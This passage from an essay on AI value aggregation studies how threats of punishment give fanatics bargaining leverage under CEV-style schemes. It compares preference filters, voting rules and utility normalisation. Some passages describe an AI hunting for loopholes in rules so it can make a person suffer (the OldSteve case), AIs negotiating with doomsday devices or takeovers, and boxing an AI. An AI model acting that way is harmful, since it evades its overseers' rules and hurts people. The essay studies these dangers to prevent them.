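If the disagreement point does not rule out hell, the punishers' ideal is worth 1 instead of 0.5, and the same condition gives q = 0.02. But guaranteed tribute is now also a solution, and so is tribute with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hell. These extra solutions exist because beyond tribute the punishers can gain only through hell, where the others lose 200 units for every unit the punishers gain. At that rate, even the punishers' small remaining sacrifice looks enormous. The extra solutions appear once hell is at least 99 times as bad as the good future is good, which is also the threshold at which Yudkowsky's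 argument starts to work.

So the punishers keep at least the leverage that the unrestricted lottery gives them, and the theory doesn't rule out their taking everything. Using the lottery as the disagreement point gives a single ROSE solution of about 3 percent. The weighted Nash solution is the same when hell is 100 times as bad, but it rises to 12 percent at 1,000 times, while the ROSE solution stays at 3 percent.

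| Rule | Greedy group threatening hell: K = 100 | K = 1,000 | Sincere punishers: K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Nash, from the lottery | 1% | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from the lottery | 50% | 91% | 51% | 92% |
| Weighted Nash from doing nothing, with the lottery as a minimum | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Weighted ROSE, from the lottery | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The two lower rows show that a rule can make this bluff worthless even though sincere hatred still brings some advantage. They also show that a threat-resistant rule can help against sincere punishers, because it stops their leverage from growing steeply with how much harm they could do.

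### Making threats less destructive

Some researchers try to limit the damage done when threats are carried out, rather than make threats less profitable. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, set out a programme of this kind in April 2026. It is based on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept.

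One kind is a surrogate goal. Vera could appoint an agent who cares about some harmless thing, such as keeping a certain worthless coin from being melted, and who would pay as much to protect the coin as to protect Vera. If melting the coin is slightly easier for Tom than hurting her, he will threaten the coin instead, since he can demand the same money and expect the same chance of getting it. But if the agent refuses and Tom carries out his threat, he melts the coin and Vera is unharmed.

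Another kind is renegotiation. In one of the Center's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree in advance that, if the demands clash, each will attempt a takeover and the device won't be used. They could also agree to simulate a war and honour its outcome.

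The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, so this approach applies more widely than the ROSE value or any other bargaining solution. But they may still refuse to take part. Tom might demand more once he knows that a failed negotiation will do little harm, so Vera has reason to agree only if he would demand the same whether or not she took part. The parties may also prefer different improvements and end up bargaining over those. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites conditions under which each party would choose to join, but some of these concern what the parties believe about those who stay out, and it is still examining how far the conditions can be relaxed.

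None of this reduces the tribute. In the examples above, the procedure is designed to keep each side's demands the same, so a greedy group would collect as much as before. If the punisher is sincere, the procedure also gives little protection against threats being carried out. Tom will accept the coin as a substitute if he dislikes hurting Vera, but not if hurting her is what he wants. Nor can this method prevent Cederborg's lesser punishment if the deal already lies on the Pareto frontier, because sparing the heretics would make the fanatics worse off by their own values.

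### Becoming sincere for gain

If a rule rewards people who want to do harm but not people who pretend to, the pretenders might try to change what they want. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* raised this objection to the best-response fallback. Setting the disagreement point by what each side would really do gives both sides an additional incentive to alter their preferences before bargaining begins. The commenter didn't think the argument was very strong, because the other schemes don't reward honesty about preferences either.

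The example of Tom and Vera suggests that bargainers can have a strong incentive to acquire a taste for harming others. Under the best-response fallback, Tom gets nothing if hurting Vera costs him $100, but he gets $500.50 if he can make himself value hurting her at $1. Under the ROSE value, that $1 taste earns him only $1, but stronger tastes also earn their full value. If he could make himself value the harm at $999, he would collect $999. Judged by his original values, which concerned only money, this change would be well worth making as long as Vera paid.

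The greedy group has a similar opportunity. Under the rule that uses the lottery only as a minimum, it gets a 1 percent chance of tribute. If its members came to want hell, and to value tribute only a tenth as much, they would get a 10 percent chance. They would then take little pleasure in the resources, but they would have approved of the plan before their values changed.

Few people can choose to hate someone because it would benefit them. Building an agent with the required preferences is easier, and surrogate goals depend on that ability. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts changing one's values as a form of commitment. On that view, Tom's new taste is a strategic threat made at an earlier stage. Testing whether he would still attack if Vera could never hear or respond to a threat fails to identify this, because by now he would. The test has to be whether he would have acquired the taste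 if she could never have rewarded him for it.

Vera could extend her policy of refusal to that earlier decision by paying nothing to anyone who took up hatred in the hope of being paid. If people knew this in advance, they would have no reason to try. But she would need to know how everyone came to have their preferences, and a mistake could do serious damage, since someone who has really come to want the harm will inflict it when she refuses. Refusing everyone would spare her the investigation and discourage pretenders, but it would leave her exposed to genuine haters whom a modest payment would have satisfied.

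An AI that combines human values could more easily avoid rewarding threats by using everyone's preferences as they stood on a date before anyone knew how the procedure would work. Nobody could then gain by learning to hate after that date. The cut-off would still reward people who already hated others, including those whose parents taught them to hate because frightening the neighbours had been useful.

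## Excluding preferences for harming other people

A cut-off date stops people from adopting hatred to gain an advantage in the bargain, but any hatred they already had still counts. A designer could go further and refuse to count any wish to hurt other people, however sincere it is and wherever it came from.

### Cederborg's rule

Cederborg proposes a filter of this kind in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, and calls the modified parliament MPCEV. The AI ignores any preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule protects everyone else whose values the AI combines.

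If Steve's sister wants him to get over an illness, her wish counts because it expresses concern for his well-being. His chess partner's wish to beat him on Sunday doesn't express such concern, but it counts too because Steve would approve of it. A fanatic's wish to see Steve tormented is excluded because it meets neither condition. The fanatic keeps his delegate, who can still bargain for a bigger temple or a share of the galaxies. But the delegate no longer has any reason to vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics' delegates don't need to make concessions to prevent it.

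Cederborg doesn't define the terms exactly, but he thinks almost any common-sense reading of them would remove the threat, which is enough to show that the flaw in PCEV is avoidable. In his view, the flaw is that the AI adopts preferences about Steve, who, as one person among billions, has practically no influence over which ones it adopts.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg turns this diagnosis into a general requirement that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He considers the requirement necessary for safety but not sufficient, and argues that no AI can both meet it and always do what a group wants. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, but everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has a view about personal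 autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that meets the requirement will leave him alone. Cederborg would therefore give up on serving the group. He compares a group's members to the cells in a person's body. A man who wants to upload his mind to a computer may be content for all his cells to die, and Cederborg sees no more reason to expect that serving a group will be good for its members than that serving this man will be good for his cells.

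### The filter in the 1 percent example

In the 1 percent example, the rule removes the punishers' wish for the others to suffer. Hell is then worth nothing to them, and their favourite outcome is tribute, which is still worth 0.5. The random-dictator point becomes 0.99 for the others and 0.005 for the punishers, the same as under Gauthier's proviso, which forbids the lottery winner from hurting anyone.

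The punishers therefore get tribute with a probability of exactly 1 percent, their share of the population. The result would be the same if hell were a million times worse, or if the punishers cared a hundred times less about resources than about hell. Among the five friends with a cake, the sadist would get 20 percent, like everyone else.

The rule also helps when the fallback is having no AI. Punishers who rated that fallback at 0.1, because they couldn't bear an AI that let heretics live in peace, got a 21 percent chance of tribute. Excluding that complaint returns their chance to 1 percent. The rule doesn't help the two followers of the Egyptian religion who each need the same stones for a different temple, since neither wish is about another person.

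A strategic threat could still get past the filter. The greedy group that commits to voting for hell has no wish to hurt anyone, so there is no harmful preference to remove. To block such threats, the procedure has to work out each person's ballot from the preferences left after filtering and ignore any commitment to vote differently.

Gauthier's proviso is weaker than Cederborg's rule in one respect, because it still lets the punishers trade for the others' suffering. Suppose that punishment comes in degrees and that, as before, a punishment of severity *s* is worth √s to the punishers. A 1 percent chance of tribute is a gain of 0.005 for the punishers and a loss of 0.01 for the others. A punishment that is sure to happen, but is one 20,000th as severe as hell, is a gain of about 0.007 for the punishers and a loss of about 0.005 for the others. Both sides prefer this punishment to the chance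 of tribute, so under the proviso their delegates would agree to something like it. Under Cederborg's rule they would not, because the punishers' delegate gives the punishment no value.

### When everyone would prefer what the filter rules out

So the filter can block a deal that everyone would prefer. The economist Amartya Sen described a general conflict of this kind in 1970. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, explains that letting people read what their neighbours dislike can lead to a result that everyone likes less than some alternative.

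In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, because he would enjoy the prude's embarrassment, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides only what he himself reads, the libertine reads the novel, even though both men would have preferred the prude to read it.

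Cederborg's rule gives the same result. It excludes the prude's wish to spoil the libertine's fun and the libertine's wish to embarrass the prude, which leaves only the libertine's wish to read the novel and the prude's wish not to.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle, which tells us to prefer whatever everyone prefers, is not acceptable as a universal rule. Chang tries to keep both the principle and the rights by letting people waive their rights, so that a right protects only someone who invokes it. The approval clause in Cederborg's rule could serve the same purpose if people may approve conditionally. The prude could agree to let the libertine's wish count if the libertine let the prude's count too, and the prude would then read the novel.

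The heretics could approve the mild punishment in the same way. Everyone who would suffer it would have to agree, and a heretic who refused would face at worst a 1 percent chance of tribute. In PCEV, however, a heretic's delegate accepts a punishment because the alternative is a chance of hell.

### Older filters

Philosophers and economists proposed similar filters long before anyone applied them to AI, mostly to fix a problem with utilitarianism. In another of Sen's examples, a poor man gains at a rich man's expense. In one case the government redistributes some of the rich man's wealth, and in the other it lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. Each man's utility is the same in both cases, so if only utilities count, the two cases are equally good, which is the kind of conclusion the filters were meant to avoid.

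The Nash solution also depends only on utilities, so it can't distinguish the cases either. A designer who wants to treat them differently has to examine people's reasons before turning their preferences into numbers. Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay of that name. As Chang reports, Goodin pointed out that facts about why people want something are still facts about their utility, so a theory can use them without ignoring what people want.

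In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi starts from people's "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. These are close to what Yudkowsky later called extrapolated volition. Harsanyi then excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are true preferences. He argues that our duties to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", because his hostile preferences are not counted.

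Harsanyi's filter lists only hostile feelings, so it may miss someone who punishes without hostility. Bob, who believes an ethical AI must punish heretics, may be an example. In one of Cederborg's versions of the case, Bob would prefer that nobody had to suffer, so Harsanyi's filter might let his wish to punish through. Cederborg's rule would exclude the wish because it isn't concern for the heretic.

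In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider exclusion. He separated personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get, and would count only the personal ones. In an example from BLTC Research, my wish to be rich counts and so does yours, but my wish that you be poor does not. If it did, I would have a say in my own life and a second say in yours. By 1992 Harsanyi had accepted this exclusion, and his *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* leaves all external preferences out of the calculation of what is best for society.

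The wider exclusion also removes kind preferences. A mother's wish for her son's health no longer counts, although the son's own wish does. Cederborg's rule counts both, which seems more humane but is open to Dworkin's objection about double counting. Under that rule, if 10,000 fans wish a singer well and nobody thinks about an orphan, the singer's interests get support from 10,000 extra preferences.

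### Yudkowsky's fallback

Unlike these filters, Yudkowsky's precaution on Arbital applies only after the ordinary procedure has produced something terrible. He imagines that 90 percent of humanity turn out, even after extrapolation, to be "selfish bastards" who would happily own artificial people as slaves and hurt them. They would enjoy this so much that the other 10 percent's objections would fail even in a moral parliament.

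His answer is a three-stage check:

1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated volition would have it do. It then works out the extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets the contributors accept or reject the first result. They may not edit it.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would act alone and without concern for others if they held unchecked power. The contributors accept or reject this fallback too.
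3. If they also reject the fallback, the AI shuts down safely and the project thinks again.

The limit on editing is meant to reduce temptation. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build such a machine, look at its plan for the future, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they could correct the plan, they would put the deaths back. He also has the AI delete two kinds of strategic thinking. The extrapolated people must not adjust their wishes to get past the check. The contributors must judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, and must not reject a tolerable one because they hope to like the fallback better.

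Yudkowsky calls the fallback a kind of "poetic justice". Suppose Alice demands that the project include the part of her that would have crushed everyone else, given the power. The people running the project can answer that if acting unilaterally without regard for others is acceptable, then they may unilaterally exclude that part without regard for her.

In the 1 percent example, the check might never reach the fallback, because a 3 percent chance of tribute is unfair but not horrible, and the contributors could well accept it. The check protects people against disasters more than against leverage. The contributors also need a way to settle their own disagreements, and if they bargain from an imagined lottery, a few punishers among them could have the same leverage over the check.

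The fallback is severe. It might leave the 1 percent with no say, and so no chance of tribute, because they would torment the rest or take all the resources if they had unchecked power. It could also exclude many ordinary people who don't want to hurt anyone but would forget about others if nobody could stop them.

| Wish | Cederborg's rule | Harsanyi's list | No external preferences | Yudkowsky's fallback |
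|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mother wants her son to be healthy | Counts | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| A man who hates heretics wants them tormented | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Bob, without malice, wants heretics punished | Ignored | May count | Ignored | Probably ignored |
| Everyone wants Dave to stop liking to crack his knuckles | Ignored | Counts | Ignored | Probably counts |
| A group wants to make something that is beautiful to itself and agonising to everyone else | Counts | Counts | Counts | Ignored |

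### Punishment for the victim's own good

An inquisitor may sincerely believe that a year of torment will save a heretic from an eternity of something worse. In his own view, he is concerned for the heretic's well-being. Cederborg's rule counts concern for well-being, but whether it counts the inquisitor's concern depends on whose idea of well-being the AI uses.

Harsanyi holds that what is good for a person is ultimately what that person would want if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. This principle would settle whether the inquisitor's wish counts as concern for the heretic. The informed heretic would ask for the torment if the inquisitor is right about the afterlife. Otherwise he would refuse it, and the wish would not count as concern.

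Even well-founded concern can cause trouble. Suppose billions of people want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles because they worry about his joints, but Dave knows all the risks and wants to continue. By Harsanyi's test, they are mistaken about what is good for him. But if the AI accepted their concern at face value, they would outweigh him, which is what Cederborg wanted to prevent. Harsanyi's 1992 paper suggests a way to limit this problem. Harsanyi writes that we needn't buy an alcoholic another drink, but in general we have no right to stop him by force. A designer could likewise let other people's concern affect what the AI offers Dave, but not what it does to him against his will.

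### Minds that do not exist yet

The rule protects the people whose values the AI combines, who on Arbital are the humans alive now, so it would not protect minds that the AI creates later. If a fanatic wants the AI to create suffering minds because this would horrify Steve, the rule still applies, since the wish is aimed at Steve. But it does not apply to someone who wants suffering minds for their own sake, or to Yudkowsky's would-be slave-owners, because their wishes are not aimed at any existing person.

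A clever AI can get around the obvious repair, which is to protect the new minds too by ignoring any preference about such a mind unless the preference is concern for that mind or the mind would approve. The AI can design a mind that approves. Cederborg showed how in a debate with Roko (2024) on *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, which would give every person a private utopia run by a personal AI. The plan's rules would prevent anyone from using a utopia as a weapon. In Cederborg's version of the rules, a created mind must consent enthusiastically to being created, and nobody may torture it.

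Bob's AI looks for a loophole in the rules that would let it punish Steve. It creates OldSteve, the person Steve would have become under certain circumstances, whom Steve regards as a version of himself. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a moral duty to exist. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, without anyone touching him. Bob's AI can make any number of copies of him.

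Roko suggested several defences, such as keeping Bob's AI from knowing that Steve exists and requiring that created minds get an honest education and a way to leave. Cederborg replied in the discussion of *The ELYSIUM Proposal* that OldSteve is not missing any information, and that a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve will find gaps that no human can foresee. He compared such defences to confining an AI in a box that it wants to leave. He argued that it is better to build an AI that does not want to hurt Steve, which is why he filters preferences instead of forbidding actions.

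For created minds, a designer could drop the approval clause and count only preferences that come from concern for the mind being created. OldSteve's consent would then not matter, because Bob's AI did not create him out of concern for him. But this rule would also exclude some harmless wishes. A couple may want a child mainly for company, and Roko expects that most people, given the resources, would fill their utopias with others who look up to them. A designer would have to decide how much of this is acceptable. Wishes like these are probably far more common than a wish for suffering.

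### Victims of crime

A woman whose brother was murdered may want the killer in prison. Her wish to be safe from him counts because it is about her own life. She may also want him to suffer for what he did. That wish is about him but isn't motivated by concern for him, so it counts only if he would approve of it, as he might if he felt remorse.

As long as prisons are needed for safety, the rule changes little. But a superintelligent AI could probably keep everyone safe without them, and then retribution would be the only reason left to imprison anyone. The rule would give the demand for retribution no weight. Many people believe that justice consists partly in wrongdoers getting what they deserve, and they would be appalled to see a bereaved sister's claim treated like a sadist's. This is probably the rule's most serious drawback, since far more people want murderers punished than want heretics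 tormented.

The woman's two wishes may also be impossible to separate. Dworkin faces this problem in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), where he defends a right not to suffer disadvantages just because other people think one's way of life ignoble. Many people dislike seeing pornographic posters on the way to the grocer, partly out of taste and partly out of contempt for those who enjoy such things. Dworkin doubts that anyone could say how much of the objection would remain without the contempt. He thinks our vocabulary for describing motives is too coarse, so more information might not help.

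Dworkin considers whether a society should ignore all such mixed attitudes or count them but never let them justify serious damage to anyone. He prefers the second option, which would permit a law that keeps the posters out of most streets but not a ban on private reading. In the murder case, the sister's mixed feelings could justify keeping the killer out of her town but not tormenting him. The rule is also practical for an AI, which would have to measure only the harm done to the killer and not the proportions of fear and vengeance in the sister's feelings.

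### Preferences about many people, or about none

An egalitarian who wants everyone to be equally wealthy has a preference about everyone, including billionaires, who would not approve of it. If the AI ignores a preference whenever anyone it concerns objects, it will ignore almost every political ideal. If it ignores only the part that concerns the objector, the ideal of equality will apply to everyone except the rich. A poor man's wish for more money would count either way, because it is about himself, so redistribution could still win support in the bargain. But that support would have to rest on self-interest, without the help of people who favour redistribution on principle.

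Bob's view is hard to classify for a similar reason. He could say that his preference is about the AI being ethical and doesn't mention Dave or Steve. But Bob thinks an ethical AI would punish heretics, so the filter has to depend on what a preference would require, not only on how its holder describes it.

But a filter that excluded every preference affecting other people would discard nearly everything, because almost any use of resources leaves less for someone else. A farmer who wants to water his fields has a preference about his fields, even if watering them leaves his neighbour downstream short of water. Cederborg's rule has to distinguish preferences about a person from preferences that merely affect her, and any way of doing so will permit some dangerous preferences.

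Yudkowsky's spoilants include a group that has no preferences about other people but whose beautiful creation happens to be agony for everyone else. If such a group makes up 1 percent of the population, and values its creation at 1 and tribute at 0.5, it gets a 3 percent chance of tribute, as in the original example. Cederborg's rule does not reduce that chance. Forbidding the winner of the imagined lottery to hurt anyone would reduce it to 1 percent. The rule therefore works better alongside a limit on harm than as a replacement for one.

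### Taking sides

Bargaining appealed to designers because nobody had to establish first whose values were correct. Filtering out preferences for harming others gives up some of that neutrality. A fanatic who has one of his deepest convictions excluded before bargaining begins may reasonably ask who decided to exclude it.

Some utilitarians would refuse on principle to filter out such preferences. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whose argument Chang discusses, accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied. Hare added that no real Nazi ever had so strong a desire, so the case was too fantastic to count against the theory. Chang answers that desires of ordinary strength could outweigh the suffering if there were enough Nazis and few enough victims. In bargaining from the imagined lottery, even one percent is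 enough for the haters to gain an advantage, so a designer who uses that method can't rely on Hare's reassurance.

Dworkin can reply to the fanatic that the filter protects neutrality. Each person gets one equal say, and someone who also has a say in how his neighbour fares has taken more than his share. This argument is persuasive against a wish that one's neighbour be poor, but less persuasive to someone who believes everybody has a duty to punish heretics, since he doesn't think of punishing them as taking an extra say for himself.

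Cederborg replies that no neutral procedure exists. Billions of people have no common will for the filter to distort until someone chooses a way to resolve their disagreements. Different reasonable-sounding methods create different "wills of humanity", and a small group of haters dominates some of these wills. A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* drew a gloomier conclusion from the same premise. The commenter argued that if combining people's values always requires value-laden choices, then "the nominal society is just a society of you", and a designer who claims to serve humanity is really serving his own idea of the good.

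The commenter is right that the choices can't be avoided, but some choices leave more for other people to decide. Adopting Cederborg's rule means taking a side on one question, whether a person may be a target of other people's hostility without her consent. The fanatic keeps his vote, his share of the resources and all his other wishes.

### Who draws the line

A power to declare other people's preferences illegitimate is easy to misuse. A government that controlled the project could classify its opponents' wish to remove it as malice, or a religious majority could decide that atheists are hostile to believers. The German philosopher Leonard Nelson had earlier proposed respecting only legitimate interests, and Harsanyi regretted that Nelson gave no clear criterion for identifying them. Harsanyi's own list of antisocial feelings has the same weakness, since people disagree about whether a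 given feeling is resentment or a sense of justice.

The danger is greater if designers can adjust the filter after seeing what it produces. Yudkowsky's ancient Greeks could restore glorious deaths to the result by ruling that anyone who wants a peaceful old age shows contempt for heroes. He therefore lets the contributors only accept or reject the result. Elsewhere on Arbital, he suggests giving the decision to one volunteer, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody else learns anything from a failed attempt.

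Cederborg's approval clause offers a different protection, because under it the person a preference is about decides whether it counts. Most of the designer's discretion lies in the other clause, which requires judging what counts as concern. A cautious designer could delete that clause and count a preference about Steve only if Steve would approve. Little would be lost, since nearly everyone would approve of a sister's good wishes. The main losers would be people who refuse help they badly need, and whose families would no longer have a say.

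Approval can also be abused, since a dictator would not approve of his subjects' wish to see him fall. But the AI would still count any objection they had to being ruled by him, because that is a preference about their own lives.

### Whether the excluded would fight the project

One purpose of extrapolating everyone's volition is to give people a plan they can support before they know what it will produce, so that they don't fight over who controls the AI. A commenter on Arbital observed that, if this is the aim, the natural method is to give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. Equal votes don't do that, because they greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Excluding preferences for harming other people also gives the fanatics who hold them a reason to oppose the plan.

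In the 1 percent example, a 1 percent chance of tribute is worth 0.005 by the punishers' unfiltered values. Any punisher who rates having no AI above 0.005 would therefore rather stop the project than let it go ahead with the filter. That threshold is so low that anyone seriously offended by a merciful AI would rate having no AI above it. The filter removes these punishers' objection from the calculation but leaves them just as free to act on it by lobbying, sabotage or building a rival machine.

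Counting a punisher's preference would not bring peace either, since his targets would then have a reason to resist. Cederborg argues that it is rational for Steve to oppose any project that adopts preferences about him without giving him influence over them, and in the example there are 99 people like Steve for every punisher. If the punishers controlled an army or a leading AI company, being outnumbered might matter less, and a designer might have to make concessions to them that no principle of fairness would support.

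Some fanatics may also have a selfish reason to accept the filter. Gregg and Jeff are heretics according to each other's religions. With the filter, neither could have an AI punish the other, but each would be safe from such punishment himself. Cederborg admits that this kind of argument can't persuade everyone. Someone who hates all humans and wants as many of them hurt as possible has no reason to see PCEV's flaw as a problem.

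## Using votes, sums or separate territories instead of bargaining

After preferences are filtered, people still have to bargain over whatever remains. A designer could instead drop bargaining altogether, since the punishers' leverage came from the concessions other people would make to avoid a lottery that nobody was going to hold. Votes and sums don't require concessions, and separate territories reduce the number of decisions people have to make together.

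### Majority rule

If the AI followed the majority, the 1 percent would get nothing. The same is true of every Condorcet rule, meaning a rule that chooses any option that beats every other option in paired votes. The good future beats both tribute and hell by 99 votes to 1. Making hell worse would not change the result, because a ballot records which option someone prefers but not how strongly.

Ignoring how strongly people feel becomes dangerous when the hostile group is large. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines that 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. Hurting them then beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so any Condorcet rule must choose it. Scott Garrabrant's variant, in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes, gives the same result, because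 the majority votes for the lottery that always produces its favourite outcome.

Majorities in ordinary politics rarely go this far, partly because a government that persecuted 49 percent of its people would risk a civil war, and a majority that barely cares won't take that risk. If a powerful AI carried out the persecution, the majority would no longer face that risk.

Cederborg notes that this majority would back down at once if it believed that chance would settle the vote, but it would still be in a strong position. A 51 percent chance of an outcome worth −100 has an expected value of about −50, and people facing that would give up nearly everything they own to avoid it. So the imagined lottery would probably lead the majority to extract heavy tribute from the 49 percent instead of tormenting them, and give small factions the leverage that majority rule denies them.

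A majority this united may never exist. If three equal groups vote on how to divide a cake, any division loses to one in which two of the groups share the third group's piece. No division beats all the others, so the voting rule needs another way to choose. A split among the other 99 percent can also help the 1 percent who want to punish. If the 99 percent were evenly divided between two good futures and delegates could trade votes, the punishers would hold the deciding vote and could ask for something in return.

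Another possibility is the Borda rule, which uses people's whole rankings. An option earns one point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) recommend the rule for moral theories that rank options without measuring the gaps between them. The rule can protect the 49 percent. Suppose the list also contains a dull future that the majority ranks last and the minority ranks second. Per hundred people, hurting the minority then earns 102 points and the good future earns 149.

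But the Borda rule is sensitive to the other options on the list. In the 1 percent example, tribute wins if the list also includes 99 variants of a mild punishment that everybody ranks below tribute but only the punishers rank above the good future. Replacing the good future with tribute then moves the outcome down one place in each of the others' rankings and up 100 places in each punisher's. MacAskill and colleagues propose weighting the options so that near-duplicates share the weight of a single option, but someone then has to choose the weights.

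### Adding up satisfaction

A designer who wants strength of feeling to count could add up everyone's utilities and choose the outcome with the highest total. In the raw units of the 1 percent example, the totals per hundred people are 99 for the good future, 0.5 for tribute and −9,899 for hell. The good future wins easily, and making hell worse only lowers hell's own total.

Sums also protect the 49 percent. If each member of the majority gained 0.01 from hurting them and each victim lost 101, the majority would gain 0.51 in total per hundred people and the minority would lose 4,949. The protection gets weaker as the number of victims falls. With a single victim, hurting her would raise the total if more than 10,100 people each gained 0.01 from it.

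These totals are meaningful only if one unit of a punisher's utility equals one unit of a victim's, and we can't establish that from people's choices. Suppose each punisher feels everything *m* times as strongly as the example's numbers suggest. Tribute then wins once *m* passes 198, and hell wins once it passes 19,800. The average punisher is very unlikely to feel things 198 times as strongly as the average victim, since human nervous systems are much alike. But there is no agreed way to measure this, and the outcome depends on it.

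This is closely related to the fanaticism that Newberry and Ord object to in maximising expected choiceworthiness, the parliament's leading rival. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) describes a woman who gives one-third probability to Kant's ethics and two-thirds to utilitarianism, and who could tell a small lie to avoid an awkward moment. Honesty scores 10 and the lie −100 under Kant's theory, while they score 1 and 2 under utilitarianism. The expected scores are 4 for honesty and −32 for the lie, so under this method she should tell the truth, although she thinks lying is probably right.

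That verdict seems sensible, but the same method is vulnerable to fanatical theories, which are hard to rule out. According to MacAskill and colleagues, every theory has amplified versions that give the same verdicts but with larger stakes. Baker argues that we can't know that all the extreme versions are false, because a theory and its amplified version give the same verdict and the same explanation in every case. The multiplier *m* raises a punisher's stakes in the same way that amplification raises a theory's.

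### Putting everyone on the same scale

The usual remedy is to rescale each person's utilities before adding them up, so that nobody gains influence by having utilities with larger numbers. The simplest method sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Ted Lockhart proposed a version of this for moral theories, arguing that it treats them fairly, as an election treats voters.

In the 1 percent example, the others' scores become 1 for the good future, 0 for hell and *K*/(*K* + 1) for tribute, where *K* is the badness of hell. The punishers' scores don't change. At *K* = 100, the good future wins with a total of 99 per hundred people, against about 98.5 for tribute. Tribute wins once *K* exceeds 197, because a very bad worst case pushes the others' scores for the good future and tribute close together. At *K* = 1,000, the difference between those two outcomes is less than a thousandth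 of the scale for each of the others, but half the scale for each punisher.

The rescaled sum also switches to tribute abruptly. At *K* = 200, it gives the punishers tribute for certain, while the weighted Nash solution with the imagined lottery gives them a 4 percent chance of it. If the punishers were one person in a thousand, the sum would give them everything once *K* passed 1,997. The bargaining rule would do so only if the hell were nearly a million times as bad as the good future is good.

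A 1 percent who were merely greedy, not hateful, and rated tribute at 1 and both other outcomes at 0 would also get tribute once *K* passed 98, which includes Yudkowsky's figure of 100. They wouldn't have to threaten anyone, as long as the AI included hell among the possible outcomes when it set the scales. If hell were left out, the good future would beat tribute by 99 to 1. Newberry and Ord mention that rescaling methods can violate principles of rational choice, and this method does so here because removing an option that would not have won changes the winner.

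If graded punishment replaces tribute, and a punishment of severity *s* is again worth √s to the punishers, the rescaled sum gives a severity of about 0.0000255, roughly a seventh of the severity under the bargain. But as in the bargain, the severity doesn't depend on how bad hell is, so the victims' loss rises with *K*, from 0.003 at *K* = 100 to about 26 at *K* = 1,000,000.

MacAskill and colleagues show how the same scaling goes wrong when one person is unsure which moral theory is right. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1 percent confident in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden and treats all forbidden acts as about equally bad. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On the 0-to-1 scale, a lie is as bad for the absolutist theory as ten billion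 lives of agony are for the utilitarian one. Under this scaling, she must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million.

In a comment under the post *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg describes human absolutists who make up one in a thousand of the population and whose religion forbids any compromise about how the world should be. They assign 1 to the world their sacred texts demand and 0 to everything else. The sum is highest for that world as long as it leaves the average unbeliever worse off by less than 1/999 of the distance between her best and worst outcomes. If her worst outcome is horrible enough, almost any world can meet that test. In PCEV, where influence comes from making deals, refusing to compromise would normally leave them with no influence.

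### Variance normalisation

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They do this by dividing each theory's scores by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The method is meant to give theories equal influence. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on the choice, and a theory's influence grows as its scores spread further from their mean, which the standard deviation measures. The method also limits the influence of theories like Sophie's absolutism, which put nearly all options at the top or bottom of their scale. These theories have a large variance for their range, so the method shrinks their scores more than those of most theories with the same range.

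Rescaling by standard deviation doesn't solve the punisher problem. If the three outcomes in the 1 percent example have equal weight, the others' standard deviation is about 47 and the punishers' is about 0.41. Per hundred people, choosing the good future over tribute raises the others' total by about 2.1 rescaled units and lowers the punisher's by 1.2. The good future wins, but tribute wins once *K* passes about 171, a slightly lower threshold than on the 0-to-1 scale.

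The threshold depends on the weights. If hell counts for only a thousandth of the total and the other two outcomes share the rest equally, the threshold rises to about 1,570. MacAskill and colleagues introduced weights here, as they did for the Borda rule, so that splitting one option into two identical ones doesn't change anyone's variance. The weights achieve that, but a designer still has to decide how much weight hell should have.

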